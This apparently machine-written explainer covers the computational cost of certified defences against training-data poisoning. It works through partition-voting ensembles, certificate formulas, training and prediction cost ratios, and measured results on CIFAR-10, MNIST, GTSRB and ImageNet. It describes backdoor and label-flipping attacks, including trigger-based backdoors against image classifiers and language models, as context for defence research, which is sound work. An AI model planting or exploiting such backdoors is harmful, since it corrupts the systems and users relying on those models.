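# The computational cost of certified defences against data poisoning

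## How voting gives a guarantee, and how its cost is counted

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds, removes or alters some of the examples used to train a machine-learning model, so that the model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. The attacker does not need to tamper with the model itself. Such attacks are possible because developers gather much of their data from websites, users and other sources that nobody has checked (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, 2020). The earliest known case, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025), was a 2006 attack that misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

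Many defences try to detect poisoned examples or limit their effect during training, but attackers have often beaten these defences by adapting to them. A certified defence instead proves that no attack below a stated size can change a given prediction. The usual method is to train many models on different parts of the data and have them vote, which takes extra computation.

### Attacks and certificates

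Label flipping is the simplest kind of poisoning. The attacker changes the labels in the training set but not the inputs, for example by marking some spam as legitimate mail. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the inputs but not the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service but antivirus software assigns the label.

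In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants training examples that carry a trigger, such as a small patch on an image or a fixed phrase in a text, along with the label the attacker wants. When the attacker later adds the trigger to an input, the model returns that label, but it behaves normally on ordinary inputs. The attack can work with very few poisoned examples. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) put a black square on 32 of about 1.28 million training images and relabelled them. A single network trained on this data assigned 70% of test images with the square to the attacker's class.

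A proof needs an exact limit on what the attacker can do. Under general poisoning, the attacker can insert or delete up to r training examples, with any content. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. Under label flipping, the attacker can only change up to r labels. This attack is weaker, so it is easier to certify against.

A certificate is a proved lower bound on how much tampering it takes to change one prediction. For label flips, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) defines it using the certified radius of a test input, which is the largest r such that relabelling at most r training examples cannot change the prediction. Any proved lower bound on that radius is a certificate, and the certificate is exact if it equals the radius. A certificate of 20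 therefore means that the prediction survives any choice of 20 changes.

A defence can certify a wrong prediction, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the defence both classifies correctly and certifies against an attack of a stated size. The median certified robustness is the attack size at which that share falls to 50%. Both measures assume that the attacker can make a different set of changes for each test input, up to the full attack size each time. Changes that would overturn one prediction may not affect another, so a single attack on many inputs would usually do less damage than these measures allow for.

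A defender also does not need a clean dataset to start from. If the data in hand contain up to r poisoned changes, a certificate of r computed from those data also covers undoing those changes, so the clean data would have given the same prediction. Likewise, in a backdoor attack, the poisoned and clean ensembles agree on an input that carries a trigger as long as the poison stays within the certificate. Wang and Feizi note that the trigger might still fool a model trained on clean data.

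### From votes to a guarantee

Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the simplest voting defence, Deep Partition Aggregation. The defender splits the training data into k groups that share no examples and trains one model, called a base classifier, on each group. All k base classifiers then vote on each input, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. Inserting or deleting one training example changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

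If the winning class A has n_A votes and a rival class B has n_B, a changed vote does the most damage by moving from A to B, which narrows the gap between them by two. After r such changes, A has n_A − r votes and B has n_B + r, so A still leads if n_A − n_B is greater than 2r. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) state the equivalent rule that a gap of at least 2r + 1 votes guarantees the prediction against r changes. The number of changes the prediction can survive is therefore about half the vote gap, which is the winner's lead over the runner-up.

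Ties add a small correction. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give a tie to the class with the smaller number. The certificate is then

ρ = ⌊(n_A − n_B − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to B and 0 if it would go to A, the brackets mean rounding down, and B is whichever rival makes ρ smallest.

Five classifiers vote on whether a picture shows a cat (class 1), a dog (class 2) or a horse (class 3), and ties go to the class with the lower number. If four vote for cat and one for dog, the certificate is 1, because cat still wins after any one vote changes, but two changes can put dog ahead by three to two. If three vote for cat, one for dog and one for horse, the certificate is also 1, because one changed vote can tie cat and dog at two each, but cat wins the tie. If dog has three votes and cat and horse have one each, the lead is the same but the certificate is 0, because one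 changed vote can tie dog with cat, and cat wins the tie.

If all five classifiers agree, the certificate is 2, the most that five classifiers can give. In general, if k classifiers agree and the attacker changes r votes, the original class keeps k − r votes and the new class gets r. The original class still wins only if k is at least 2r + 1, or 2r if the tie rule favours it. Withstanding 100 changed votes therefore takes about 201 classifiers, even when they all agree.

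The models' votes can be nearly unanimous. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 groups of 100, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on each group, and let the 500 models vote on which tool to call. For the median test case, an attacker had to poison at least 249 examples to change the call to a different valid one, and the highest possible guarantee was 250. The ensemble picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the language model without fine-tuning.

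The proof requires that adding or removing one example affect only one group. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each image to a group by a hash, a fixed function of the image's own contents (in their case the sum of its pixel values). If the defender assigned examples by their position in a list, a single insertion at the top would shift every later example into a different group and could change every vote. Levine and Feizi also sort each group before training and fix the random seeds, so that a group with unchanged contents always yields the same classifier. An altered image can leave one group and enter another, so it counts as two changes. For label flips alone, the defender can group examples without looking at their labels, and each flip then affects only one group.

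*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generalises the argument to cover linked data such as citation networks. If one poisoned item can reach at most d groups, the prediction survives r poisoned items whenever d × r is no more than ρ. Placing each example in several groups therefore divides the number of poisoned items the certificate covers by the number of copies, unless the extra data widen the vote gap or a finer analysis recovers the loss. Ensembles that draw their training sets at random, such as the bagging method in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020), need a different argument, and their certificates hold only with high probability.

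All of this assumes that one poisoned example is always enough to change a base classifier's vote. A certificate that makes this assumption and uses only the votes is called a black-box certificate. In practice, a classifier often withstands more poisoning than this. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of a set of human preference data with a backdoor, then compared one model trained on all of it with an ensemble of 20 models, whose certificates could not exceed 10 changes. In the worst case they report, the attack succeeded 49% of the time on the single model and 6% on the ensemble, even though there was far more poison than the certificates covered. White-box certification is an attempt to prove some of this extra resistance by working out how much tampering each base classifier can withstand.

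### How many classifiers a guarantee takes

Let p be the share of votes that go to the winner and q the share that go to the runner-up. With k classifiers the vote gap is k(p − q), and half of it has to reach r. Leaving aside ties and rounding, this gives

k = 2r / (p − q).

With p at 60% and q at 20%, a certificate of 100 requires 500 classifiers. A closer vote, 35% to 25%, requires 2,000. Each input has its own p and q, so the formula applies to one input at a time. To certify half of all test inputs, a defender needs enough classifiers to certify the input with the median gap between p and q.

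But p and q depend on k. Adding groups leaves each classifier with less data, so the classifiers make more errors and their votes spread across more classes. The average vote share of the correct class equals the average accuracy of the base classifiers, which can fall fast. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training, Levine and Feizi (2020) measured a base accuracy of 56% with 50 groups and 23% with 1,000. Gosch and colleagues (2026) found that the problem was worse on Cora-ML, a citation network whose nodes belong to seven classes. With 281 groups, each classifier had on average four labelled nodes to learn from, fewer than the number of classes. Even with 80 groups, the ensemble's accuracy was close to 40%, against about 79% for one model trained on everything. They recovered most of the loss by having each classifier generate extra labels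 for itself, so how fast p falls depends on the learning method as well as the amount of data.

In an invented example, a defender wants a certificate of 30 and finds that p − q is 0.5 with 50 groups, so the formula gives an estimate of 120 classifiers. With 120 groups, p − q drops to 0.3, so the certificate is only 18 and the estimate rises to 200. With 200 groups, p − q is 0.2, the certificate is 20, and the estimate rises to 300. With 300 groups, p − q is 0.12 and the certificate falls to 18. The learner doesn't reach the target at any of these sizes, and past some point adding classifiers weakens the guarantee.

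Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed that a limit of this kind holds for every defence, whether or not it uses voting. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, then a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. The intuition is that when one example in n is poisoned, a sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average, so no sample large enough to learn from is reliably clean. They proved the conjecture for several simple problems, including one where each class follows a bell-shaped distribution around an unknown centre, but not in general.

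For a voting defence, N/n is also roughly the number of groups the data can be split into while each is still large enough to learn from. If a task needs 500 examples and the defender has 50,000, that is about 100 groups, so the guarantee can cover at most about 50 changes. Wang and Feizi recommend the same ratio as a guide to the largest usable k. A defender can find this ratio by training a single model on smaller and smaller fractions of the data until its accuracy becomes unacceptable, which takes far less computation than training a series of ensembles.

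### Counting the cost

Training hundreds of models often does not take hundreds of times the usual computation. The standard count, given in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, multiplies the operations for one forward and backward pass by the number of examples and the number of epochs, or complete passes over the data. A base classifier that sees a hundredth of the examples for the usual number of epochs therefore uses a hundredth of the computation.

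Dividing the ensemble's count by that of one ordinary model trained on the full data gives the training ratio:

training ratio = sum over base classifiers of (share of data seen) × (relative model cost) × (relative passes over the data).

Relative model cost is the computation that the base classifier needs for one example, divided by what the ordinary model needs. At prediction time the amount of training data no longer matters, because every base classifier has to process the input:

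prediction ratio = sum over base classifiers of (relative model cost).

If 100 classifiers are each the same size as the ordinary model and trained for the usual number of epochs on their own hundredth of the data, the training ratio is 100 × 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 1 and the prediction ratio is 100. If training on such small groups took five times as many epochs, the training ratio would be 5 and the prediction ratio would still be 100. If every classifier were instead trained on the whole dataset for the usual number of epochs, both ratios would be 100. With 100 classifiers, only using smaller models or sharing computation between them can lower the prediction ratio.

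Ghitu and Wicker matched training computation in this way in their experiments on preference data. They trained the single model for 5,000 steps and each of the 20 models in the ensemble for 250.

Elapsed time is distinct from the amount of computation. In a 2022 summary of Epoch AI's method, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues described two ways to estimate computation. One counts operations, and the other multiplies training time by the number of processors, their peak speed, and the fraction of that speed actually reached. The same computation can therefore take a long time on one processor or a short time on many. Base classifiers suit parallel hardware well because none has to wait for another during training. With one processor per classifier, training takes as long as the slowest classifier.

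On a single processor, fixed overheads can make training time grow even when the amount of computation does not. In 2020, Levine and Feizi split the 60,000 images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into 1,200 groups and needed 0.33 minutes per classifier, or about 6.6 hours in total. With 3,000 groups they needed 0.27 minutes per classifier, or about 13.5 hours, because starting up each classifier took time however little data it had. Ghitu and Wicker have since trained and deployed their 500 fine-tuned language models in under two hours on one graphics processor.

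Their ensemble was slow at prediction. One model took 0.3 seconds to make a prediction, and 500 models running one after another on the same processor took 150 seconds. Running all 500 at once would cut the wait to 0.3 seconds, but it would require 500 times the hardware and save no computation. Generating text is slower still if the models vote on every word fragment, because all of them must finish one fragment before any can start the next.

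As with prediction, a hundred full-sized models need a hundred times the storage of one, and the defender must either hold them all in memory or load them in turn for every input. Certification cost, the computation that turns the votes into a certificate, is negligible for a black-box certificate, which needs only a count and a subtraction. A white-box certificate can take far more computation because it requires analysing the inside of each base classifier. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier exact method for neural networks was practical only up to a few hundred training examples.

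How the extra computation for prediction compares with the computation for training depends on how many predictions the model makes. Sevilla and colleagues count about three times as many operations in a forward and backward pass together as in a forward pass alone. Training an ordinary model on 50,000 examples for 100 epochs therefore takes as much computation as about 15 million predictions. The 100 classifiers in the example above add 99 forward passes to every prediction, so after about 150,000 predictions the extra computation equals the computation used to train the model.

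## Deep Partition Aggregation: one classifier for each disjoint group

Most later voting defences modify part of Deep Partition Aggregation, so its costs are the baseline for theirs. The main concern in building the ensemble is to prevent any one example from affecting more than one classifier.

### Building the groups and training the classifiers

To assign an example to a group, the defender divides the example's hash by the number of groups, k, and uses the remainder as the group number. Levine and Feizi use the sum of an image's pixel values as the hash, so if k is 50 and the values add up to 394,217, the remainder is 17 and the image goes into group 17. The possible sums need to cover a range much wider than k so that the remainders spread fairly evenly over the groups.

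The hash may use only the example itself, so that inserting one image never moves another to a different group. Gosch and colleagues also let the hash use data the attacker cannot change. For example, in a network whose node features are trustworthy, they assign each link to a group based on the features of the two nodes it joins.

Hashing makes some groups larger than others, which slightly lowers accuracy because a classifier usually loses more from having fewer examples than it gains from having more. Levine and Feizi measured the effect in their variant for label flips, where the images are trustworthy and the defender can divide them evenly. With 3,000 groups on MNIST, even division raised median certified robustness from 606 to 645. Under general poisoning, the attacker can insert images and disrupt the order in which they are assigned to groups, so the defender has to accept uneven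 groups. When data are scarce, some classifiers may have nothing to learn from. Gosch and colleagues had this problem when they divided the labels of the Cora-ML citation network into more than 100 groups.

An altered image counts as two changes because it can switch groups. If an attacker brightens one pixel of the image above by one step, the sum becomes 394,218 and the image moves from group 17 to group 18, so two classifiers may change their votes. A certificate of 9 therefore covers nine inserted images, nine deleted images or any mixture of nine, but only four altered ones. An attacker could keep the pixel sum unchanged and disturb only one group, but the certificate has to cover the worse case. A thousand poisoned images that all fell into one group would change only one vote, but an attacker who knows the hash can spread them across groups to affect more votes.

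Levine and Feizi sort each group and fix its random seed, which determines the initial weights and how images are cropped, so that the classifier depends only on the group's contents. They use the group's number as the seed. The proof would also hold if every group had the same seed, but the classifiers would then tend to make the same mistakes. Distinct seeds raised the ensemble's accuracy in all seven of their supervised tests, by up to 0.9 percentage points, without adding computation.

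Any quantity computed from the whole dataset can break the separation between groups. Levine and Feizi started with code that rescaled images using constants from the full training set, even when training on a small part of it. They recomputed the constants within each group. With shared constants, one inserted image would have slightly shifted every classifier's inputs, and the proof would have failed.

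### Training time

Levine and Feizi used the same small convolutional network for every classifier. In 2020, they reported the average training time for one group on a single graphics processor (GPU). The totals below are that time multiplied by the number of groups. GTSRB is a German collection of 39,209 traffic-sign images in 43 classes.

| Dataset | Groups | Images per group | Base classifier accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Median certified robustness | Minutes per classifier | Total minutes |
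|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 | 1.49 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 | 0.58 | 145 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none | 0.30 | 300 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 | 0.33 | 396 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 | 0.27 | 810 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 | 2.64 | 132 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 | 1.60 | 160 |

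The total for each dataset rises with the number of groups because each training run has a fixed overhead. Levine and Feizi observed this overhead but did not break it down. It probably includes loading software, setting up the network and processing batches too small to use the GPU fully.

The size of this overhead can be estimated from the totals. If each run takes a fixed time a, and passing all the data through the networks takes a time b that does not depend on k, then

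total time = k × a + b.

Fitting this to the CIFAR-10 results for 50 and 1,000 groups gives about 0.24 minutes for a and 63 minutes for b. Overhead then takes up 12 of the 75 minutes with 50 groups, and nearly 240 of the 300 minutes with 1,000. The fit is rough, giving 122 minutes for 250 groups when the measured total was 145. But the two MNIST results give almost the same overhead, 0.23 minutes per run, which would account for 690 of the 810 minutes that 3,000 groups took.

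By the same fit, training one ordinary network on all of CIFAR-10 would take a little over 63 minutes. Training with 50 groups would take about 1.2 times as long, and with 1,000 groups nearly five times as long, even though the training ratio is about 1 in both cases.

How much the overhead matters depends on the hardware and the network. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, ran the method on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, on a desktop computer with no separate graphics card. Training with 500 groups used over 200 watt-hours more than training with 15, an increase of only a little more than 10% for 33 times as many runs. This is probably because passes over the data take far longer than starting each run on such a slow machine. They compared only these two settings, and accuracy fell from about 80% with 15 groups to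 about 50% with 500.

Ten GPUs would train the 1,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers in about 30 minutes instead of 300, but the defender would still pay for 300 GPU-minutes and the energy they use. With one GPU per classifier, training would take 0.30 minutes for 1,000 groups and 1.49 minutes for 50, because each of the 1,000 groups is smaller, but few defenders have 1,000 GPUs available.

### What the extra groups buy

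On CIFAR-10, using more groups increases training time and makes the median guarantee worse. Going from 50 groups to 250 and then to 1,000 quadruples the training time, while accuracy falls from 70.16% to 55.65% to 44.52% and median certified robustness falls from 9 to 5 to nothing. With 1,000 groups, the ensemble classifies fewer than half the test images correctly even without an attack, so it cannot certify half of them against any attack.

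Using more groups has one advantage that the median does not show. Fifty groups can certify an image against at most 25 changes, while 250 groups can certify up to 125, and Levine and Feizi found that using more groups tended to produce larger certificates for some images. A defender who wants protection against 30 changes therefore needs more than 50 groups, although with 250 the guarantee would cover only a minority of images.

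On MNIST, by contrast, raising the number of groups from 1,200 to 3,000 increases median certified robustness from 448 to 509 changes and lowers accuracy by only 2.5 points. However, training takes twice as long, and the defender needs 1,800 more classifiers to certify 61 more changes, or about 30 classifiers for each one.

The difference comes from how many examples each task needs. With 50 images per group, a base classifier gets 77% of handwritten digits right but only 23% of CIFAR-10 photographs, although both datasets have ten classes. This fits Wang and colleagues' conjecture that the amount of poisoning a dataset can tolerate depends on its size divided by the number of clean examples a learner needs.

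The benefit of using more groups can disappear suddenly. On traffic signs, doubling the groups from 50 to 100 cuts the ensemble's accuracy from 89.2% to 55.9% and median certified robustness from 20 to 4, even though each classifier still has about nine images per class on average. Levine and Feizi got better results by preprocessing the images to even out their brightness, which varies a great deal. With 50 groups, this raised accuracy to 91.8% and median certified robustness to 23. It also helped substantially with 100 groups, probably because a small group is likely to lack examples of some signs in some kinds of light.

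### Testing the estimate of k

These results can be used to test the estimate k = 2r / (p − q) for the number of classifiers, where r is the certificate and p and q are the vote shares of the winner and the runner-up. The difference p − q for the median image can be calculated from k and the median certificate. On CIFAR-10 it falls from 0.36 with 50 groups to 0.04 with 250. The certificate with 250 groups is therefore 5, whereas it would be 45 if the difference had stayed at 0.36. On MNIST the difference falls from 0.75 with 1,200 groups to 0.34 with 3,000. Levine and Feizi's ensemble therefore needed 3,000 classifiers for a certificate of 509, whereas the formula gives about 1,360 for a difference of 0.75.

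A defender might also try to calculate a certificate from the average accuracy of the base classifiers, which is easier to measure. If they take that accuracy as p and assume that the wrong votes are spread evenly over the other classes, they can calculate q, and then a certificate for any k.

| Dataset | Groups | Estimated p − q | Estimated certificate | Measured median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.52 | 13 | 9 |
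| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 0.28 | 35 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.15 | 73 | none |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 0.74 | 447 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 0.44 | 659 | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 0.73 | 18 | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 0.34 | 17 | 4 |

The estimate is accurate to within about 10% in the two cases where base classifiers are right more than 70% of the time. In all other cases it is too high, by a factor of seven for CIFAR-10 with 250 groups. One reason is that wrong votes tend to collect on a similar class, such as dog for a picture of a cat, which strengthens the runner-up. The other is that images differ in difficulty. When an ensemble classifies only 56% of images correctly, it barely gets the median image right, so the median certificate has to be small.

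The formula is therefore only as accurate as the value of p − q, which the defender has to measure at the group size they intend to use. They can estimate it by training only part of the ensemble. Training 50 of the 3,000 MNIST classifiers would take about 13.5 minutes instead of 13.5 hours, and would typically give each class's share of the vote on each test image to within about seven percentage points.

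### The cost of each prediction

The prediction ratio equals the number of classifiers, which ranges from 50 to 3,000 for the ensembles above. Wang and Feizi later reduced the ratio by using smaller networks.

In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) tried to remove the factor of k. They split the training texts into k groups and fine-tuned a copy of BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, on each. They had all k models label the whole training set, and trained one final model on the resulting mixtures of labels. Only that final model has to run at prediction time.

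This variant was the best of the defences they compared. Without a defence, a backdoor that used flipped labels succeeded on every attempt against a film-review sentiment classifier. With 100 groups, the attack succeeded 16.8% of the time against the ordinary vote and 13.6% against the single final model, and accuracy fell from 95.3% to about 88% in both cases. With only five groups, 76.2% of attacks still succeeded against the vote. The final model has no certificate, however. It learns from every text in the training set, including the poisoned ones, so the argument that each example can change only one vote no longer applies.

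The variant also requires one training run beyond the k needed for the vote. Gupta and Krishna wrote that training k models "might not be practical for every researcher and NLP practitioner". On the film reviews, one ordinary model took them 1.5 hours, while the ensembles took 8.3 hours with five groups, 11.5 hours with ten and 13.2 hours with 20. The method alone can't easily explain these increases, because every model made three passes over its data, so five models with a fifth of the data each should have taken about 1.5 hours plus overhead. Gupta and Krishna used three types of GPU and gave the times as approximate averages, so differences between machines may account for part of the gap. In 2026, Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 language models in under two hours, which suggests that training is now a smaller obstacle when the groups are small.

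### Adding and deleting data

Because the groups are disjoint, the defender can add or remove an example by retraining only the classifier for its group. Altering an example requires retraining at most two classifiers. With 50 groups on CIFAR-10, retraining after one deletion takes 1.49 minutes, compared with 75 minutes to retrain all 50 classifiers.

The defender has to retrain the affected classifier from scratch, with the same seed, because the proof requires it to depend only on what the group now contains. If the defender kept training the old network, it would also depend on examples that have since been removed and on the order in which examples arrived. Changing the number of groups, k, means retraining every classifier, because almost every example gets a new remainder.

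Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, used the same design for another purpose, to let companies delete people's data on request without retraining a whole model. They worked out how quickly the saving runs out. If a defender collects m deletions and handles them together, and each is equally likely to fall in any group, the expected share of classifiers to retrain is

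1 − (1 − 1/k)^m.

With 50 groups, 50 deletions affect about 64% of the classifiers and 150 deletions affect about 95%. In general, retraining only the affected classifiers saves almost no work once there are three times as many deletions as groups. With 3,000 groups, 150 deletions affect only about 5% of the classifiers. On MNIST, retraining those would take about 40 minutes instead of 13.5 hours, so frequent small deletions are one reason to prefer many groups. If requests are handled one at a time, the saving is gone sooner, once there are about as many deletions as groups.

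Bourtoule and colleagues divided 250,000 shopping records into 20 groups and saved each model at several stages of training, so that retraining could start partway through. Retraining after eight deletions was 4.63 times as fast as starting over and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. With more than 20 groups, accuracy fell by over five points even on their simpler tasks.

Large batches of new data remove the advantage, because hashing scatters them over all the groups. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, avoid this by grouping examples by date. They tested the idea on news headlines, which arrived at an average of 2,703 a month. Hashing a month's headlines into 24 groups would almost certainly mean retraining all 24 classifiers. Wang and Feizi instead train one new classifier on the latest month and let the 24 most recent classifiers vote.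 A monthly update therefore takes one training run, the same as retraining an ordinary model on the latest month.

Their certificates hold for any attack that began recently enough or was short enough, however many examples it poisoned, provided the attacker cannot forge dates. For a sizeable share of headlines, the prediction was safe from any attack that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier. Using more months of data strengthened the guarantee but slightly lowered accuracy, because news topics change and the older classifiers had learned from older headlines.

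## Deep Partition Aggregation on ImageNet with narrower networks

Levine and Feizi used the same network architecture for all k base classifiers, so each prediction took k times the computation of a single network. In 2023, Wang and Feizi questioned whether a classifier trained on only 1/k of the data needs to be as large as one trained on all of it. They tried smaller networks on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, far larger than the datasets in earlier tests of certified defences.

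### The square-root rule

The width of a convolutional layer is the number of channels it produces, where each channel is a map of one feature across the image. Every output channel is computed from every input channel, so the computation is proportional to the number of input channels times the number of output channels. Halving the width of the whole network halves both numbers and cuts the computation to a quarter. Dividing the width by the square root of k therefore cuts it to 1/k.

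With 16 groups, the defender divides every width by four. A layer with 256 input and 256 output channels has 65,536 channel pairs to process. The narrow version has 64 of each, so it has 4,096 pairs, a sixteenth as many.

If every layer followed this rule, the two ratios would be

prediction ratio = k × (1/k) = 1

training ratio = k × (1/k) × (1/k) = 1/k.

The training ratio has two factors of 1/k because each network sees 1/k of the data and needs 1/k of a full-size network's computation per example. Together, sixteen narrow networks would use as much computation as one full-size network to make a prediction, and a sixteenth as much to train. The number of weights also grows with the square of the width, so the ensemble would need about as much storage as a single full-size network.

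Wang and Feizi note that Transformers and most other common designs depend on width in the same way. They present the rule as a simple starting point and say a better one may exist.

### Measured times

Wang and Feizi used ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 test images, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Their single model was a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, at twice its usual width. They trained every network for 20 epochs on one RTX A4000 workstation graphics card. Base width in the table is the width of the network's first group of layers, which sets the width of the rest.

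| Networks | Base width | Total training (hours) | Training time relative to single model | Relative time in theory | Predicting 50,000 images, batches of 128 (seconds) | Batches of 512 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5.3 | 1 | 1 | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 74 | 3.7 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 28.9 | 26.6 |
| 4 | 64 | 3.3 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 32.1 | 29.9 |
| 7 | 48 | 3.0 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 47.2 | 44.7 |
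| 9 | 42 | 2.9 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| 16 | 32 | 2.9 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 119.4 | 77.9 |

All five ensembles trained faster than the single model, but none came close to the theoretical reduction in training time. In theory, 16 networks should have trained in 20 minutes, but they took 2.9 hours. Prediction should have taken the same time for every ensemble, but with 16 networks and batches of 128 it took eight times as long as with the single model. Narrowing the networks still reduced prediction time to 119.4 seconds, from the about 237 seconds that 16 full-size networks would have taken.

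The comparison also depends on which single model is used. Wang and Feizi trained one network of width 64 on all the data in 3.4 hours, and its accuracy was 1.8 percentage points below that of the network of width 128. Training three networks takes slightly longer than training this one, and training 16 takes about 15% less time. One network of width 64 needs about eight seconds to classify the test images, a quarter of the time for the ensemble of four, so 16 networks take about 15 times as long. Most of the saving in training time therefore comes from using a narrower network, which does not require a defence.

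### Why the savings fell short

Wang and Feizi attribute this to layers that do not follow the square rule. The output layer always has 1,000 outputs, one for each class, and the first layer always receives three colour channels, so halving the network's width only halves the computation in these layers. They take up a growing share of the total as the rest of the network shrinks. Wang and Feizi expect the savings to last down to smaller widths on tasks with fewer classes.

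However, the output layer can account for only a small part of the gap, because it makes up between one and two per cent of the operations in a standard ResNet-50 on images of this size, even at width 32.

The training times point to a larger cause. Wang and Feizi also trained a network of width 256, which took 12.8 hours. The times for widths 128 and 256 fit the formula

hours = 2.8 + 2.5 × (width / 128)².

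This formula also predicts the time for the single network of width 64 and the totals for all five ensembles to within 0.2 hours. About 2.8 hours of training therefore seem not to depend on width, nearly all of the 2.9 hours that 16 networks took. This time is probably spent loading images and starting each operation on the graphics card, which take about as long for a narrow network as for a wide one.

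By the same formula, narrowing saves more when the original network is wider. Replacing one network of width 256 with 16 of width 64 would cut training from 12.8 hours to about 3.4. But the network of width 256 is only one point more accurate than one of width 128, so few developers would choose it.

Prediction time depends on batch size. A graphics card processes a batch of images in parallel, and a narrow network may leave part of it idle. With batches of 128, each network of width 32 took 7.5 seconds to classify the test images, longer than the 6.5 seconds for a network of width 42. With batches of 512, the network of width 32 took 4.9 seconds. An ensemble that processes requests one at a time would probably save even less than the table shows.

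The network's design may also have contributed. Wang and Feizi identify their single model as Wide ResNet-50-2, which doubles the width of only the inner layers of each block, according to PyTorch's *wide_resnet50_2* documentation. If Wang and Feizi narrowed only those layers, a typical block at width 32 would need about an eighth of the computation of one at width 128, instead of a sixteenth. Sixteen networks at width 32 would then need about twice the computation of one at width 128, even on ideal hardware.

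### Hashing and sorting the images

The defender also has to assign each image to a group and put each group in a fixed order, but this takes almost no computation. Wang and Feizi hashed each image using a weighted sum of its pixel values instead of a plain sum. They multiplied each of the image's 12,288 values by a random weight, added the results, and used the remainder after division by a prime number just above 2⁴⁸ as the hash. The probability that two different images have the same hash is at most one in that prime. With two independent sets of weights, Wang and Feizi put the chance of any match among the 1.28 million images at about 10⁻¹⁷.

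They added random weights partly because some researchers had assumed that an attacker could easily steer poisoned images into a chosen group by adjusting the pixel sum. Random weights make this harder, though the certificate holds even if the attacker can do it.

Hashing the whole dataset this way takes about 31 billion multiplications, less than a hundred-thousandth of the number needed for training. Hashing also speeds up sorting. Earlier defences sorted images by comparing them pixel by pixel, which in the worst case takes on the order of D × N × log N steps for N images with D values each. Sorting by hash, including the hashing itself, takes on the order of N × (log N + D) steps, about 20 times fewer for these images. The worst case is unlikely, though, because most pairs of images differ within the first few pixels.

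### Accuracy

The ensembles were much less accurate than the single model. Wang and Feizi measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is the first guess, and top-100 accuracy, the share whose correct class is among the first 100 guesses. For top-100 accuracy, each network votes for each of its 100 most likely classes.

| Groups | Top-1, ensemble | Top-1, one network on one group | Top-100, ensemble | Top-100, one network on one group |
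|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | 52.53% | 97.03% | 97.03% |
| 3 | 35.92% | 32.88% | 92.70% | 90.92% |
| 4 | 32.06% | 24.02% | 91.95% | 85.71% |
| 7 | 25.96% | 18.56% | 88.72% | 81.20% |
| 9 | 23.57% | 15.40% | 86.85% | 77.33% |
| 16 | 18.29% | 10.93% | 83.17% | 72.27% |

Most of the accuracy loss comes from dividing the data. A single network of width 64 classifies 50.72% of images correctly after training on the full dataset, but four networks of the same width classify 32.06% correctly when each trains on a quarter of the images. Short training may have made this worse, since 20 epochs on a sixteenth of the data give a network a sixteenth as many updates.

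In exchange for this loss, the defender gets a small guarantee. Out of 1.28 million training images, three networks can certify a prediction against at most one change, and 16 networks against at most eight. Wang and Feizi did not report certified accuracy on ImageNet, but all five ensembles have top-1 accuracy below 50%, so they have no median certified robustness.

The ensembles resisted some attacks well beyond these limits. With 32 poisoned images, Wang and Feizi's backdoor succeeded 70% of the time against the single model and 23% against 16 networks. With 384, it succeeded 98% of the time against the single model and about 97% against the ensemble. A fainter trigger, a single black pixel, needed far more poison. With 1,281 poisoned images, it succeeded 67% of the time against the single model and 0.35% against 16 networks.

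Dividing the data gives each network about the same percentage of poisoned images as the full dataset, but far fewer of them. Wang and Feizi found that a network often memorises a handful of poisoned images without learning to respond to the trigger on new ones, which they call poisoning overfitting. This protects the ensemble in practice, but it doesn't strengthen the certificate because it depends on the attack and the learning method.

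### Estimating the largest usable number of groups

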